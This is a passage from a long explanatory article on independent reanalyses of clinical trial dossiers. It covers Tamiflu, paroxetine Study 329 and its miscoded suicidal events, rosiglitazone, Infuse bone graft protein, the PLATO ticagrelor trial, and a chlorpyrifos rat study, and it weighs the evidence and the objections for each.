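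Dobson and colleagues also ignored complications in the first 48 hours, as Kaiser and colleagues had done in 2003, because they assumed the drug could not yet have worked. The assumption is reasonable, but if early complications are equally common in both groups, leaving them out makes the relative benefit look larger.

In a response to The BMJ's *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir* (2017), Timothy Uyeki of the CDC and specialists from other agencies and medical societies argued that including uninfected people in the analysis is misleading and "biased toward not finding benefit". Cochrane's choice to include them suits a doctor who prescribes on symptoms alone. A doctor with a fast, accurate test, which Uyeki and colleagues said had recently become available, should look at the results for infected people. Heneghan calculated that, even if Dobson's result is right, treating 1,000 people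 of whom 30% have influenza would prevent about three hospital admissions.

Dobson's analysis considerably weakened the reviewers' suggestion that Tamiflu works by damping the immune response. If the drug worked that way, it should also help people with other infections, but the analysis found no benefit in adults without influenza.

### How officials responded

Public health agencies did not change their positions in 2014. The CDC announced on the day the Cochrane review came out that it still recommended the drugs. In September a committee of Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, rejected the findings, according to CEBM. In October NICE decided that the review was unlikely to change its recommendations.

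Britain had the most money at stake, because its Department of Health had spent almost £424 million on a stockpile of about 40 million doses. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, heard evidence on 20 October 2014. England's chief medical officer argued that the review did not apply to a pandemic and said she would make the decision to stockpile again. Godlee and Heneghan replied that observational studies could not establish a benefit. Godlee added that there must be a trial of Tamiflu or a newer antiviral in the next pandemic, because not running one "would itself be unethical".

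Officials were entitled to treat Tamiflu's benefit in a pandemic as unknown and buy the drug as insurance. That justification differs from the one in the American plan of 2005, which was based on the assumption that the drug would help.

The Cochrane group proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) delete Tamiflu from its list of essential medicines, which many countries use as a model for their own. In 2017 the WHO's expert committee kept the drug but moved it from the core list to the complementary one and restricted its use to critically ill hospital patients. Mark Ebell, writing in the BMJ, welcomed this as a removal that was "better late than never", but Uyeki and colleagues pointed out that the drug was still on the list. They also cited a review by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control that found the evidence sufficient to support using such drugs in outbreaks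 and pandemics.

The committee had reserved Tamiflu for the patients in whom no randomised trial had compared it with placebo or no antiviral treatment.

### A trial in intensive care

That comparison came in 2026. REMAP-CAP is an international trial that tests several treatments for severe lung infections at once and drops a treatment when its results cross a limit set in advance. Its investigators assigned critically ill patients with confirmed influenza to Tamiflu for five days, Tamiflu for ten days or no antiviral. On 13 March 2026 the trial's safety board stopped both Tamiflu groups because they had crossed the limit for inferiority, according to Communicable's *Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?*, a podcast on infectious diseases. The investigators posted the full results as a preprint in July. ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu “Pre-Release”* (2026) gives the main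 figures:

| Group | Patients | Died within 90 days | Adjusted odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antiviral | 124 | 13.7% | 1 (comparison) |
| Tamiflu, five days | 162 | 19.8% | 2.13 |
| Tamiflu, ten days | 156 | 19.4% | 2.17 |

The investigators calculated a probability of about 98% that Tamiflu increased deaths. The result was unexpected, and there are reasons to be cautious about its size. The percentages imply only about 17 deaths in the group without an antiviral. Combining the two Tamiflu groups without the adjustments gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 (interval roughly 0.85 to 2.7), so the strength of the finding depends partly on the adjustments. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate effects, because a run of chance results can help push them over the stopping threshold.

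Even the unadjusted interval rules out a halving of deaths among patients this ill. It doesn't directly contradict Muthuri's 0.50, which was for treatment within 48 hours of falling ill. Patients in REMAP-CAP had been ill for a median of five days and were already receiving support for their breathing or circulation. Evidence of harm was much weaker among those who entered the trial less than five days into the illness than among those who entered later, but the groups are too small to show that timing explains the difference.

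After the REMAP-CAP results, Australian intensive care units were advised to pause Tamiflu for critically ill patients, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*. But RECOVERY, a large British trial that is also testing flu antivirals in hospital patients, continued. Its independent data monitors reviewed the REMAP-CAP results alongside their own unpublished data and "saw no cogent reason" to change the trial, their chairman wrote in a letter (Sandercock 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report*). Peter Horby, one of RECOVERY's two leaders, had told *Nature* in 2014 that the Cochrane findings were not surprising.

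### The newer observational studies

Studies of patient records have continued to find benefits from Tamiflu. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* covered 11,073 hospital patients and used target trial emulation, which means planning a randomised trial and then following that plan as closely as possible with existing records. The in-hospital death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with Tamiflu (interval 0.9 to 2.8). This is more believable than a halving, but the method cannot balance differences between patients that the records do not capture.

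In August 2026 a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* linked early treatment of children in hospital to a 31% lower risk of needing intensive care, according to CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids*. For milder illness, *Association of antiviral use for influenza among non-severe cases with subsequent hospitalization* (2026) found fewer hospital admissions among people who took an antiviral, with a risk ratio of 0.76 in those aged 2 to 64 without high-risk conditions. That study also covered baloxavir, a newer drug, and urged caution.

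*Rate of use and effectiveness of oseltamivir in the treatment of influenza* (Shim, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis in people with heart or lung disease, reported that Tamiflu roughly halved admissions (risk ratio 0.48, interval 0.28 to 0.80). Critics had said the Cochrane review lacked such high-risk patients. But some of the evidence is the same Roche data that started the dispute, because the meta-analysis draws on the 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues. Its other sources on effectiveness include an unblinded Chinese trial of 56 people and a study of prescription records.

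### Current advice and the 2014 findings

Official advice had changed little by late 2026. The CDC still recommends Tamiflu as soon as possible for hospital patients with suspected or confirmed influenza, even more than 48 hours into the illness, according to The Skeptics Guide to Emergency Medicine's *What Have You Done for Me Lately* (2026). The WHO's treatment guideline conditionally recommends it for severe influenza and suggests considering a ten-day course for the critically ill. Ten days was the longer of the two courses that did badly in REMAP-CAP.

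*Antiviral Drugs for Seasonal Influenza* (2026), from the American prescribers' bulletin The Medical Letter, also recommends prompt treatment for outpatients at high risk of complications. For healthy outpatients, it says only that doctors can consider an antiviral within the first 48 hours. It acknowledges that most of the controlled trials were too small to assess serious complications, and it calls for formal peer review of the REMAP-CAP results.

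| Cochrane's position in 2014 | Later evidence | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu relieves adults' symptoms less than a day sooner | Dobson and colleagues found a gain of 17.8 hours among everyone treated | Supported |
| It causes nausea and vomiting | Dobson and colleagues found risk ratios of 1.60 and 2.43 | Supported |
| The trials do not show that it prevents pneumonia | Dobson and colleagues relied on unconfirmed diagnoses | Supported, but whether it prevents pneumonia is undecided |
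| It has no clear effect on outpatients' admissions | A reduction in infected adults, based on 31 admissions, and favourable observational studies | Undecided |
| It causes psychiatric events | No effect in the adult treatment trials | Weakened |
| It does not work by attacking the virus | No benefit in adults without influenza | Weakened |

Whether Tamiflu causes psychiatric events remains unresolved. Dobson and colleagues analysed only treatment trials, whereas the reviewers' main evidence came from prevention trials. Uyeki and colleagues cited a study of American health records from 2007 to 2010 that found no increase in such events among outpatients who took Tamiflu for flu. Neither that study nor Dobson's analysis covers healthy people who take the drug for weeks to avoid catching flu.

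## Study 329 and the harms recorded under other names

The team that reanalysed Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, read some of the completed case report forms, whereas the Tamiflu reviewers had only blank ones. The team found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour mostly appeared in the trial's records and journal article as "emotional lability", a term that also covers crying.

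Paroxetine is an SSRI that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in 2000, began Study 329 in 1994 at psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. The trial randomly assigned 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, placebo or imipramine, an older antidepressant. The protocol's two main outcomes were the change in score on the Hamilton depression scale and the share of patients who responded, including anyone whose score ended at 8 or below.

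### A favourable article about a failed trial

In July 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 coauthors published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

The company had been less confident in private. The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015) quotes a 1998 internal paper on this trial and another, whose stated aim was to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit any harm from them. According to an internal email from February 2001, the company had planned a large media campaign "until we actually viewed the results".

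The FDA received the data from Study 329 in 2002, along with data from two other trials of paroxetine in young people with depression. Its reviewer, Mosholder, found in his *Clinical Review* (2002) that all three had failed on their main outcomes. In one, 60% of patients responded on paroxetine and 58% on placebo, and in another the placebo group improved slightly more. He wrote that Study 329 "should be considered as a failed trial", though he saw some signs of benefit in its secondary outcomes.

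American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, although the FDA had not approved the drug for depression at those ages. Doshi (2015) cites this figure from the New York attorney general's office in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*, along with a marketing claim that the trial had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

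In June 2004 the attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials in children. GSK settled in August, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post online the study reports of its paroxetine trials in children and adolescents. By then British regulators had advised against using the drug for depression in this age group, and later in 2004 the FDA required all antidepressants to carry its strongest warning, about suicidal thinking and behaviour.

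### Getting the forms

The reanalysis came out of the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, launched it with others in the BMJ in June 2013. They asked companies and investigators to publish their unpublished trials and correct their misreported ones. If a company did not commit to doing so, outsiders could write the article from the trial's documents.

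GSK told Jon Jureidini, a psychiatrist at the University of Adelaide, that the 2001 article on Study 329 reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, and did not offer to correct it. Jureidini assembled a team, and Doshi's *Putting GlaxoSmithKline to the test over paroxetine* (2013) describes its negotiations with the company. GSK wanted an analysis plan before releasing the electronic data, and the team sent one that it had mostly copied from the company's protocol.

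GSK at first refused to release the case report forms because they contained names and other identifying details. The team replied that, judging by the blank forms, the only identifiers not already in the public study report were patients' initials, which GSK could black out in minutes. GSK eventually provided about 77,000 pages through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours reading a third of the forms. These covered 93 participants, including the 85 whom the study report listed as having withdrawn and eight others who had become suicidal.

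### No clear benefit on the planned outcomes

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reported that average depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20). The respective response rates of 67%, 59% and 55% did not differ significantly either.

The protocol defined a difference of 4 points on the Hamilton scale as large enough to matter. The published standard errors put the difference between paroxetine and placebo at roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points, an interval that just excludes 4. The response rates are less conclusive, with an odds ratio of 1.6 and an interval from about 0.9 to 3.0, so a useful benefit remains possible. Le Noury and colleagues called paroxetine "ineffective", which is a little stronger than this trial alone can establish, but the other two trials support the same conclusion.

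The efficacy results could be checked without the case report forms, because the team's figures for the planned outcomes matched those in the study report exactly. The article reached a different conclusion because it relied on four outcomes that were not in the protocol, the only ones with significant results. *Study 329*, a later reply to critics by Jureidini, Healy and colleagues, reports that the company and investigators had added 19 outcomes to the original eight. If the drug had no effect and the 27 outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. Because measures of depression overlap, the true chance is lower, but false positives tend to occur together.

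### From "suicidal" to "emotional lability"

A suicidal event in the trial typically went through these steps:

1. The investigator described the adolescent's suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the case report form, in the investigator's own words.
2. The company copied those words into the study report's listings, beside a preferred term from its own dictionary, usually "emotional lability".
3. The study report's summary tables counted the preferred terms, without the original words.
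4. The article grouped emotional lability with headache and dizziness under "nervous system". Its table covered only side effects above a frequency of 5%.

GSK's *Seroxat Article 31* (2004), a response to European regulators, confirms that most possibly suicide-related events in its paroxetine trials were coded as "emotional lability", which also covered "crying" and "mood changes". GSK had to search the investigators' original wording to find the possibly suicide-related events.

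The grouping in the last step made the difference between the drug and placebo look smaller. The article reported 115 nervous system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Headache and dizziness accounted for 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, about four times as many. The study report had counted headaches under "body as a whole".

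The number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour differs between the records. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, comparing paroxetine with placebo on the published counts.

| Record | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Study report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 |

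One of the four cases on imipramine and one of the two on placebo were only possible cases. Renaming events explains only part of the rise from 7 to 11. Patients who stopped treatment reduced their dose gradually over one to two weeks, and the company assigned events from those weeks to the trial's six-month continuation phase. Le Noury and colleagues counted those events with the ones from the first eight weeks. That is reasonable, since stopping paroxetine can cause psychiatric symptoms, but it is a separate decision from how to code the events.

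### What only the forms could show

After the 2004 settlement, GSK posted the report without its appendices. Readers could not see that the code was misleading, because the summary tables left out the investigator's original words. The company posted the listings, where readers can compare those words with the code, only after Doshi inquired in 2012.

Zarin and Tse (2016), in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, argue that public registration of trials and their results could have revealed most of Study 329's other problems, such as the switched outcomes. They credit the case report forms with revealing the miscoded events. But Le Noury and colleagues counted suicidal patients using the study report and its appendices, and the original wording in the listings was enough to expose much of the renaming. Zarin and Tse's warning still applies to many data-sharing schemes, which would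 release only the coded data. If a listing omits the original wording, only the forms can show what the investigator wrote.

The forms were essential for finding events that no one had copied into the listings at all:

| Forms checked | Events on the forms | Events in the listings | Missing from the listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine (31 patients) | 159 | 136 | 23 |
| Imipramine (40) | 257 | 240 | 17 |
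| Placebo (22) | 77 | 67 | 10 |

The listings missed similar shares of events on paroxetine (14%) and placebo (13%), so these omissions did little to distort the comparison of totals. The kind of event matters more. Of the 23 events missing on paroxetine, 12 were psychiatric, compared with 4 of the 10 missing on placebo. These figures can't be extended to the other 182 participants, because the team chose people who had dropped out or become suicidal. The forms it checked were also missing at least 1,000 pages.

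The team also used the forms to check why people had left the trial. The study report did not list suicidality as the reason for any withdrawal, either in the first eight weeks or in the dose-reduction period that followed. Le Noury and colleagues counted five withdrawals for suicidality on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo. The company had classed some withdrawals under the broad heading "adverse event including intercurrent illness", and one of these followed a suicide attempt.

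### The original authors' objections

Keller and eight of his coauthors rejected the reanalysis in a letter reproduced in Healy's *Study 329* (2015). They wrote that the academic authors, not the company, had added the extra outcomes before anyone knew who was taking which drug. They said they did this because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. That would be a legitimate reason if they had recorded it at the time. The study report mentions an analysis plan from about two months before the unblinding, but neither GSK nor the authors produced it when the reanalysis team asked for it. Jureidini and colleagues also pointed out that two of the four favourable outcomes were based on the Hamilton scale.

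Keller's group objected that the team had recoded the side effects with MedDRA, a dictionary that was not available during the trial. That is a fair defence of the original coders' choice of dictionary, but it does not explain why the article referred to suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Jureidini and colleagues replied that the investigators had described suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and that MedDRA stayed closer to their wording.

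Recoding still involves judgment. Le Noury and colleagues named three cases that others might classify differently. If all three were on paroxetine and a stricter coder removed them, the count would be 8 against 2 and the p-value about 0.10. Paroxetine would still have the larger number, but the evidence from this trial would be weaker.

The letter also criticised the team for requiring statistical significance for benefits but not testing harms. Le Noury and colleagues had already explained that the trial was too small to test harms properly, and published all the counts instead. Keller's group was right that confidence intervals would have helped readers. But the article's non-significant results offered little reassurance, because in a trial this small a difference of 5 cases to 1 could easily be real and still not reach significance.

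The reanalysts had taken sides before they began. Jureidini had criticised the article since 2003, and a law firm had paid him for expert analysis in a class action over the trial. David Healy, who helped code the harms, was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. Doshi advised the team without pay while he was an editor at the BMJ, which published the result. The team acknowledged that others might see it as biased. Its coders did not know which drug each patient had taken, and it published its coding so that others could change it. An independent panel would have been a stronger safeguard. *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials of antidepressant drugs* (2004) describes how the FDA, concerned about misclassified cases, had outside experts judge suicidal events in the paediatric trials of several antidepressants that year.

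GSK's own analysis is the best support for the team's finding on suicidal events. According to a memo by an FDA reviewer, the company searched its paediatric paroxetine trials for such events and had people judge them without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It found significantly more suicide-related events on paroxetine than on placebo. Regulators knew about the risk more than a decade before the reanalysis, which showed how the trial's article had obscured it. The article's claim that paroxetine was effective was unsupported, and its claim that the drug was "generally well tolerated" is hard to reconcile with the record.

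### The article since 2010

The journal's editor, Andrés Martin, looked into the complaints and decided in July 2010 to take no action, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, including charges over its promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and its part in the article. Neither the settlement nor the reanalysis led the journal to add a correction.

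On 8 September 2025 a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. He had previously represented families whose children died by suicide after taking paroxetine. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice of possible problems that are still under review. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Doshi called the notice "devoid of detail" because it did not specify the concerns.

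A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026, ruling that Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good or service under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. The ruling did not address whether the article was accurate, and Murgatroyd can file again. In April the journal had still not announced the outcome of its review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

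Researchers also still disagree about how antidepressants in general affect suicide risk. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, argue that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase deaths by suicide among younger people. That could be true even if paroxetine increases adolescents' suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are far more common than deaths.

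### A publicly funded trial

Researchers have also used the RIAT approach on STAR\*D, a large trial of depression treatment funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). In *Restoring STAR\*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) used patient-level data downloaded from NIMH to study patients who had not recovered on the SSRI citalopram, or could not tolerate it, and who then added bupropion or buspirone.

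The reanalysis excluded 124 patients who did not meet the trial's own criteria, 22% of those in the original analysis. Of these, 54 were already in remission before they started the second drug. The protocol defined remission by a Hamilton score from an assessor who did not know which treatment the patient was receiving. The trial's summary articles instead used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic, which the protocol had ruled out as a measure of results.

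| Added drug | Remission, summary articles | Remission, original article (Hamilton scale) | Remission, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bupropion | 39.0% | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| Buspirone | 32.9% | 30.1% | 25.8% |

Xu and colleagues tested whether their rates differed significantly from the published ones, but they used a test that assumes two separate groups of people, and both sets of rates came from largely the same patients. The differences come from the choice of patients and outcome, not from sampling error. The reanalysis did not change the finding that the two drugs led to similar remission rates. It also found that new suicidal thoughts were more common with buspirone (13.9%) than with bupropion (3.6%), a comparison that the original investigators had not published. Xu and colleagues had not expected this difference and called for other studies to check it.

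## Other reanalyses of opened dossiers and how they fared

### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

According to McGauran and colleagues, the 2004 settlement over paroxetine committed GSK to an online register with summary results of all the trials it sponsored after a set date. These included trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug on sale since 1999. Doshi and colleagues write that the drug's main trials had lost track of too many patients and had focused on blood sugar rather than on illness and death.

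Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic searched the register, journals and FDA documents for heart attacks in trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007), they pooled 42 trials with 27,847 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than in the comparison groups. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, a review of diabetes drugs, gives the confidence interval for the odds ratio as 1.03 to 1.98 and credits the analysis with the boxed warning that the FDA added that year. The agency's advisers had voted 20 to 3 in July that the drug increased heart risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class.

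The estimate came from only 158 heart attacks, 86 among 15,565 people on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,282 in the comparison groups. Pooling the groups gives rates of 0.55% on rosiglitazone and 0.59% without it, which seems to favour the drug. The odds ratio suggests a higher risk on rosiglitazone because Nissen and Wolski correctly compared patients within each trial. Some trials put far more people on rosiglitazone than in the comparison group, and where those trials enrolled low-risk patients, they lowered the drug's pooled rate.

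With so few events, the choice of statistical method matters. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that went to the FDA in 2010. In 15 of them nobody had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21 all the events were in one group. The usual odds ratio calculation fails when a group has no events, so analysts either drop the trial or add a small number, such as 0.5, to each count. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under other corrections. But Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had published their own meta-analysis of the drug, replied that the several methods tried in Friedrich's *Rosiglitazone* all gave a similar increase in risk. Both observations can be true, because an estimate can stay about the same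 while its interval includes 1 under some methods and not others.

GSK answered with early results from RECORD, a trial of 4,447 people that European regulators had asked for in 2000. The final hazard ratio for heart attacks, which compares the risk at any given time, was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase Nissen and Wolski had reported, so RECORD could not refute their finding. Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking rosiglitazone. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, read patient files from the trial and concluded that it had missed heart problems, more often in people on the drug.

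In September 2010 the EMA suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control. The FDA also asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the events in the RECORD trial. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that Duke confirmed the original findings. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015.

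By then GSK was sharing individual participant data with researchers. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, published by Joshua Wallach and colleagues in the BMJ in 2020, used data from 33 trials. The table also includes a 2010 update by Nissen and Wolski.

| Analysis | Data | Heart attacks, ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Group totals, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
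| RECORD, 2009 | One trial | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2010 | Group totals, 56 trials | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | Individual data, 33 trials | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | The same, plus group totals from 103 trials | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |

Wallach's team found more heart attacks in the individual patient data than in GSK's summaries in 26 of the 29 trials where they could compare the two. Yet the fuller count made rosiglitazone look less dangerous than the first estimate had. The claim that it causes heart attacks is now unsupported, though an increase of a third would still fit the data. The evidence on heart failure is stronger, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (interval 1.14 to 2.09).

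### A bone graft protein, analysed twice

Most reanalyses have only one team, so a reader can't tell how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the people analysing it. Medtronic, an American medical device maker, paid for a test of how much each contributes. Its product Infuse contains rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use Infuse to fuse vertebrae without taking a graft from the patient's hip.

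In 2011 Eugene Carragee and colleagues reported in the *Spine Journal* that 13 company-sponsored articles, covering 780 patients treated with rhBMP-2, had reported no adverse events attributed to it. From FDA documents and other studies, they estimated that the true risk was 10 to 50 times what the articles had suggested. Medtronic then gave Yale University its trial data and a grant of about $2.5 million. Yale commissioned separate analyses from a team at Oregon Health & Science University led by Rongwei Fu and a team at the University of York led by Mark Simmonds. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published both in June 2013.

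| Compared with a hip bone graft | Oregon | York |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrae fused at two years | Similar | 12% more often (2% to 23%) |
| Disability and pain at two years | Similar | Disability score better by 3.5 points out of 100 (0.5 to 6.5), too little to matter to patients |
| Cancer, risk ratio | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) at two years | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) |
| View of the cancer result | Increased risk, but few cases and of many kinds | Inconclusive |

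The teams agreed that the protein gives no worthwhile advantage in pain or disability, the outcomes a patient would most want to know about. They differed on whether it improves fusion on an X-ray or scan. Their cancer results are compatible, since the intervals overlap from 1.98 to 4.54 and the teams made different decisions about which studies and cases to count.

The Oregon team went further. It found it difficult to identify any clear use for rhBMP-2 and wrote that the early articles had misrepresented the product through selective reporting. Medtronic maintained that the reviews supported Infuse for its approved uses, and Infuse stayed on the market. Later evidence supports York's caution about cancer. Gregory Cooper and Tzuyung Kou followed about 146,000 older Americans after spinal fusion and found about the same cancer rate with the protein as without it (hazard ratio 0.99, confidence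 interval 0.95 to 1.02). Their study was observational but far larger than all the trials combined.

The agreement is encouraging, but the conditions favoured it. Both teams were experienced in systematic reviews, had no stake in the product and received the same files. In the dispute over reboxetine, by contrast, IQWiG and the British regulator started from different sets of trials.

### Recounting heart attacks in PLATO

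Marciniak, the FDA officer who had criticised RECORD, also reviewed ticagrelor (Brilinta), AstraZeneca's drug to prevent blood clots in people with heart attacks or unstable angina. Its main trial, PLATO, compared it with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients in 43 countries. The *New England Journal of Medicine* reported in 2009 that 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes within a year, against 11.7% on clopidogrel. But in the United States, the risk was 27% higher on ticagrelor. Marciniak recommended against approval because of the quality of the data, but the FDA approved the drug in 2011.

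*Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), a BMJ investigation, used trial records and unpublished data that the journal had obtained or verified through a freedom of information request. These records and data show how the number of heart attacks counted by the hospitals differed from the number counted by the central committee that judged each event. The risk ratios below are calculated from these counts and the sizes of the two groups.

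| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As hospitals reported them | 504 | 548 | 0.92 (0.81 to 1.03) |
| After the committee's decisions | 504 | 593 | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.95) |

The committee's decisions made the difference statistically significant. Trials have such committees because hospitals apply definitions differently, and this one was not supposed to know who had received which drug, so its effect on the result is not in itself evidence of bias. But Doshi also found that of 20 deaths whose cause the committee could not agree on, 17 were in the clopidogrel group. In six of these, the final classification changed whether the death counted towards the main result, and every change favoured ticagrelor.

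Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, analysed the adjudication committee's full list of 10,704 events, which they obtained from the FDA after suing for it. Disagreements between hospitals and the committee were fairly balanced across all events. But among the 1,878 events in the main result, the committee's decision favoured ticagrelor in 139 of the 211 disagreements and clopidogrel in 72.

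Serebruany and colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 485 trillion, which is far too extreme. If each of the 211 events had been equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200,000 trials. Assuming equal likelihood is also too simple, because if ticagrelor works, the clopidogrel group has more real events for a committee to find. But a true reduction of 16% would explain a split of only about 115 to 96, and the actual split was wider. Other statistics in the article are plainly wrong. For example, it gives a ratio of 2.31 for heart attacks with an interval from 2.79 to 43.94, which doesn't contain 2.31.

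The main author, Victor Serebruany, is also a party to the dispute. He sued AstraZeneca in 2012 under a law that rewards whistleblowers. The US Department of Justice investigated and dropped the matter in 2014, and its spokesperson told the BMJ that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". Serebruany and his coauthors, who include the now retired Marciniak, concede that they have no proof that the committee knew who was taking which drug.

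The documents also show that the journal article left out 78 deaths. It reported 905, while an internal company report listed 983. Of the 78, 33 occurred after the follow-up period and 45 came to light after the patients had withdrawn their consent. Those 45 should have been counted in an analysis of everyone randomly assigned, but including them would not remove the difference in deaths between the two drugs. The article counted 399 deaths on ticagrelor and 506 on clopidogrel. Even if all 45 had been on ticagrelor, the risk ratio would be 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.99. The accuracy of the hospitals' records is in more serious doubt. One investigator in South East Asia was almost certain that no patient had died at a site for which the FDA's data list four deaths.

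AstraZeneca told the BMJ it had "nothing to add" to its statement from 2014. The *New England Journal*'s editor did not dispute the omission but doubted that a 15-year-old article needed correcting. Several later trials have not found the same advantage. In one that AstraZeneca funded, mostly in Japanese patients, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor had a main-outcome event, compared with 6.3% of those on clopidogrel. Eric Bates, a coauthor of the American guidelines that recommend ticagrelor, wants them reappraised. He believes that better treatment since PLATO has left fewer events for the drug to prevent, but he does not think the trial was wrong.

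According to the BMJ Group, a second BMJ investigation, in June 2025, reported serious misreporting in the platelet studies that supported ticagrelor's approval. Brophy and Gelman, in *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials*, added that those studies had enrolled people with stable heart disease, whereas doctors mainly use ticagrelor in emergencies. The outside evidence makes the PLATO trial's result less certain but does not reverse it.

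### Chlorpyrifos and the cerebellum

Pesticide makers also submit dossiers, and much of the evidence in them comes from rats. In 1998 a contract laboratory finished a study for Dow of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide the company sold for decades. Pregnant rats were given 0.3, 1 or 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day until their pups were 11 days old. The laboratory reported harm to the pups' brains only at the highest dose, and attributed it to underfeeding because the mothers were ill and eating less.

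Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, began with a journal summary of a pesticide study, published in 2000, in which the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, appeared smaller in female pups at every dose. They obtained the full study under freedom of information law and divided the height of each pup's cerebellum by the weight of its brain. In both sexes, this ratio was 8 to 11% lower at the low and middle doses than in untreated pups. The laboratory had averaged the changes across all brain regions, which can hide damage to one of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency had objected to this averaging in 2000.

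Each group contained only six pups of each sex, and Mie and colleagues picked out the cerebellum after seeing the summary. With nine brain regions, three doses and two sexes, about three of 54 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. But chance would rarely produce highly significant results for the same region in both sexes at two doses.

Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019) replied for the manufacturer and the laboratories in *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”*. They wrote that the laboratory had prepared the brains from the control and high-dose groups 39 days before those from the other two groups. Brain tissue shrinks in preservative, so the extra time could have produced a false effect at the two doses in question. They also pointed out that the middle-dose rats had normal brain measurements as adults and that no dose had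 affected behaviour.

This is a good explanation if the dates are right. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, answered that the explanation contradicts the study's description of its methods, and that the preservative would have had to shrink only the cerebellum. The normal behaviour is only weakly reassuring, because the laboratory's tests had failed to detect behavioural effects from lead, which is known to damage the developing brain.

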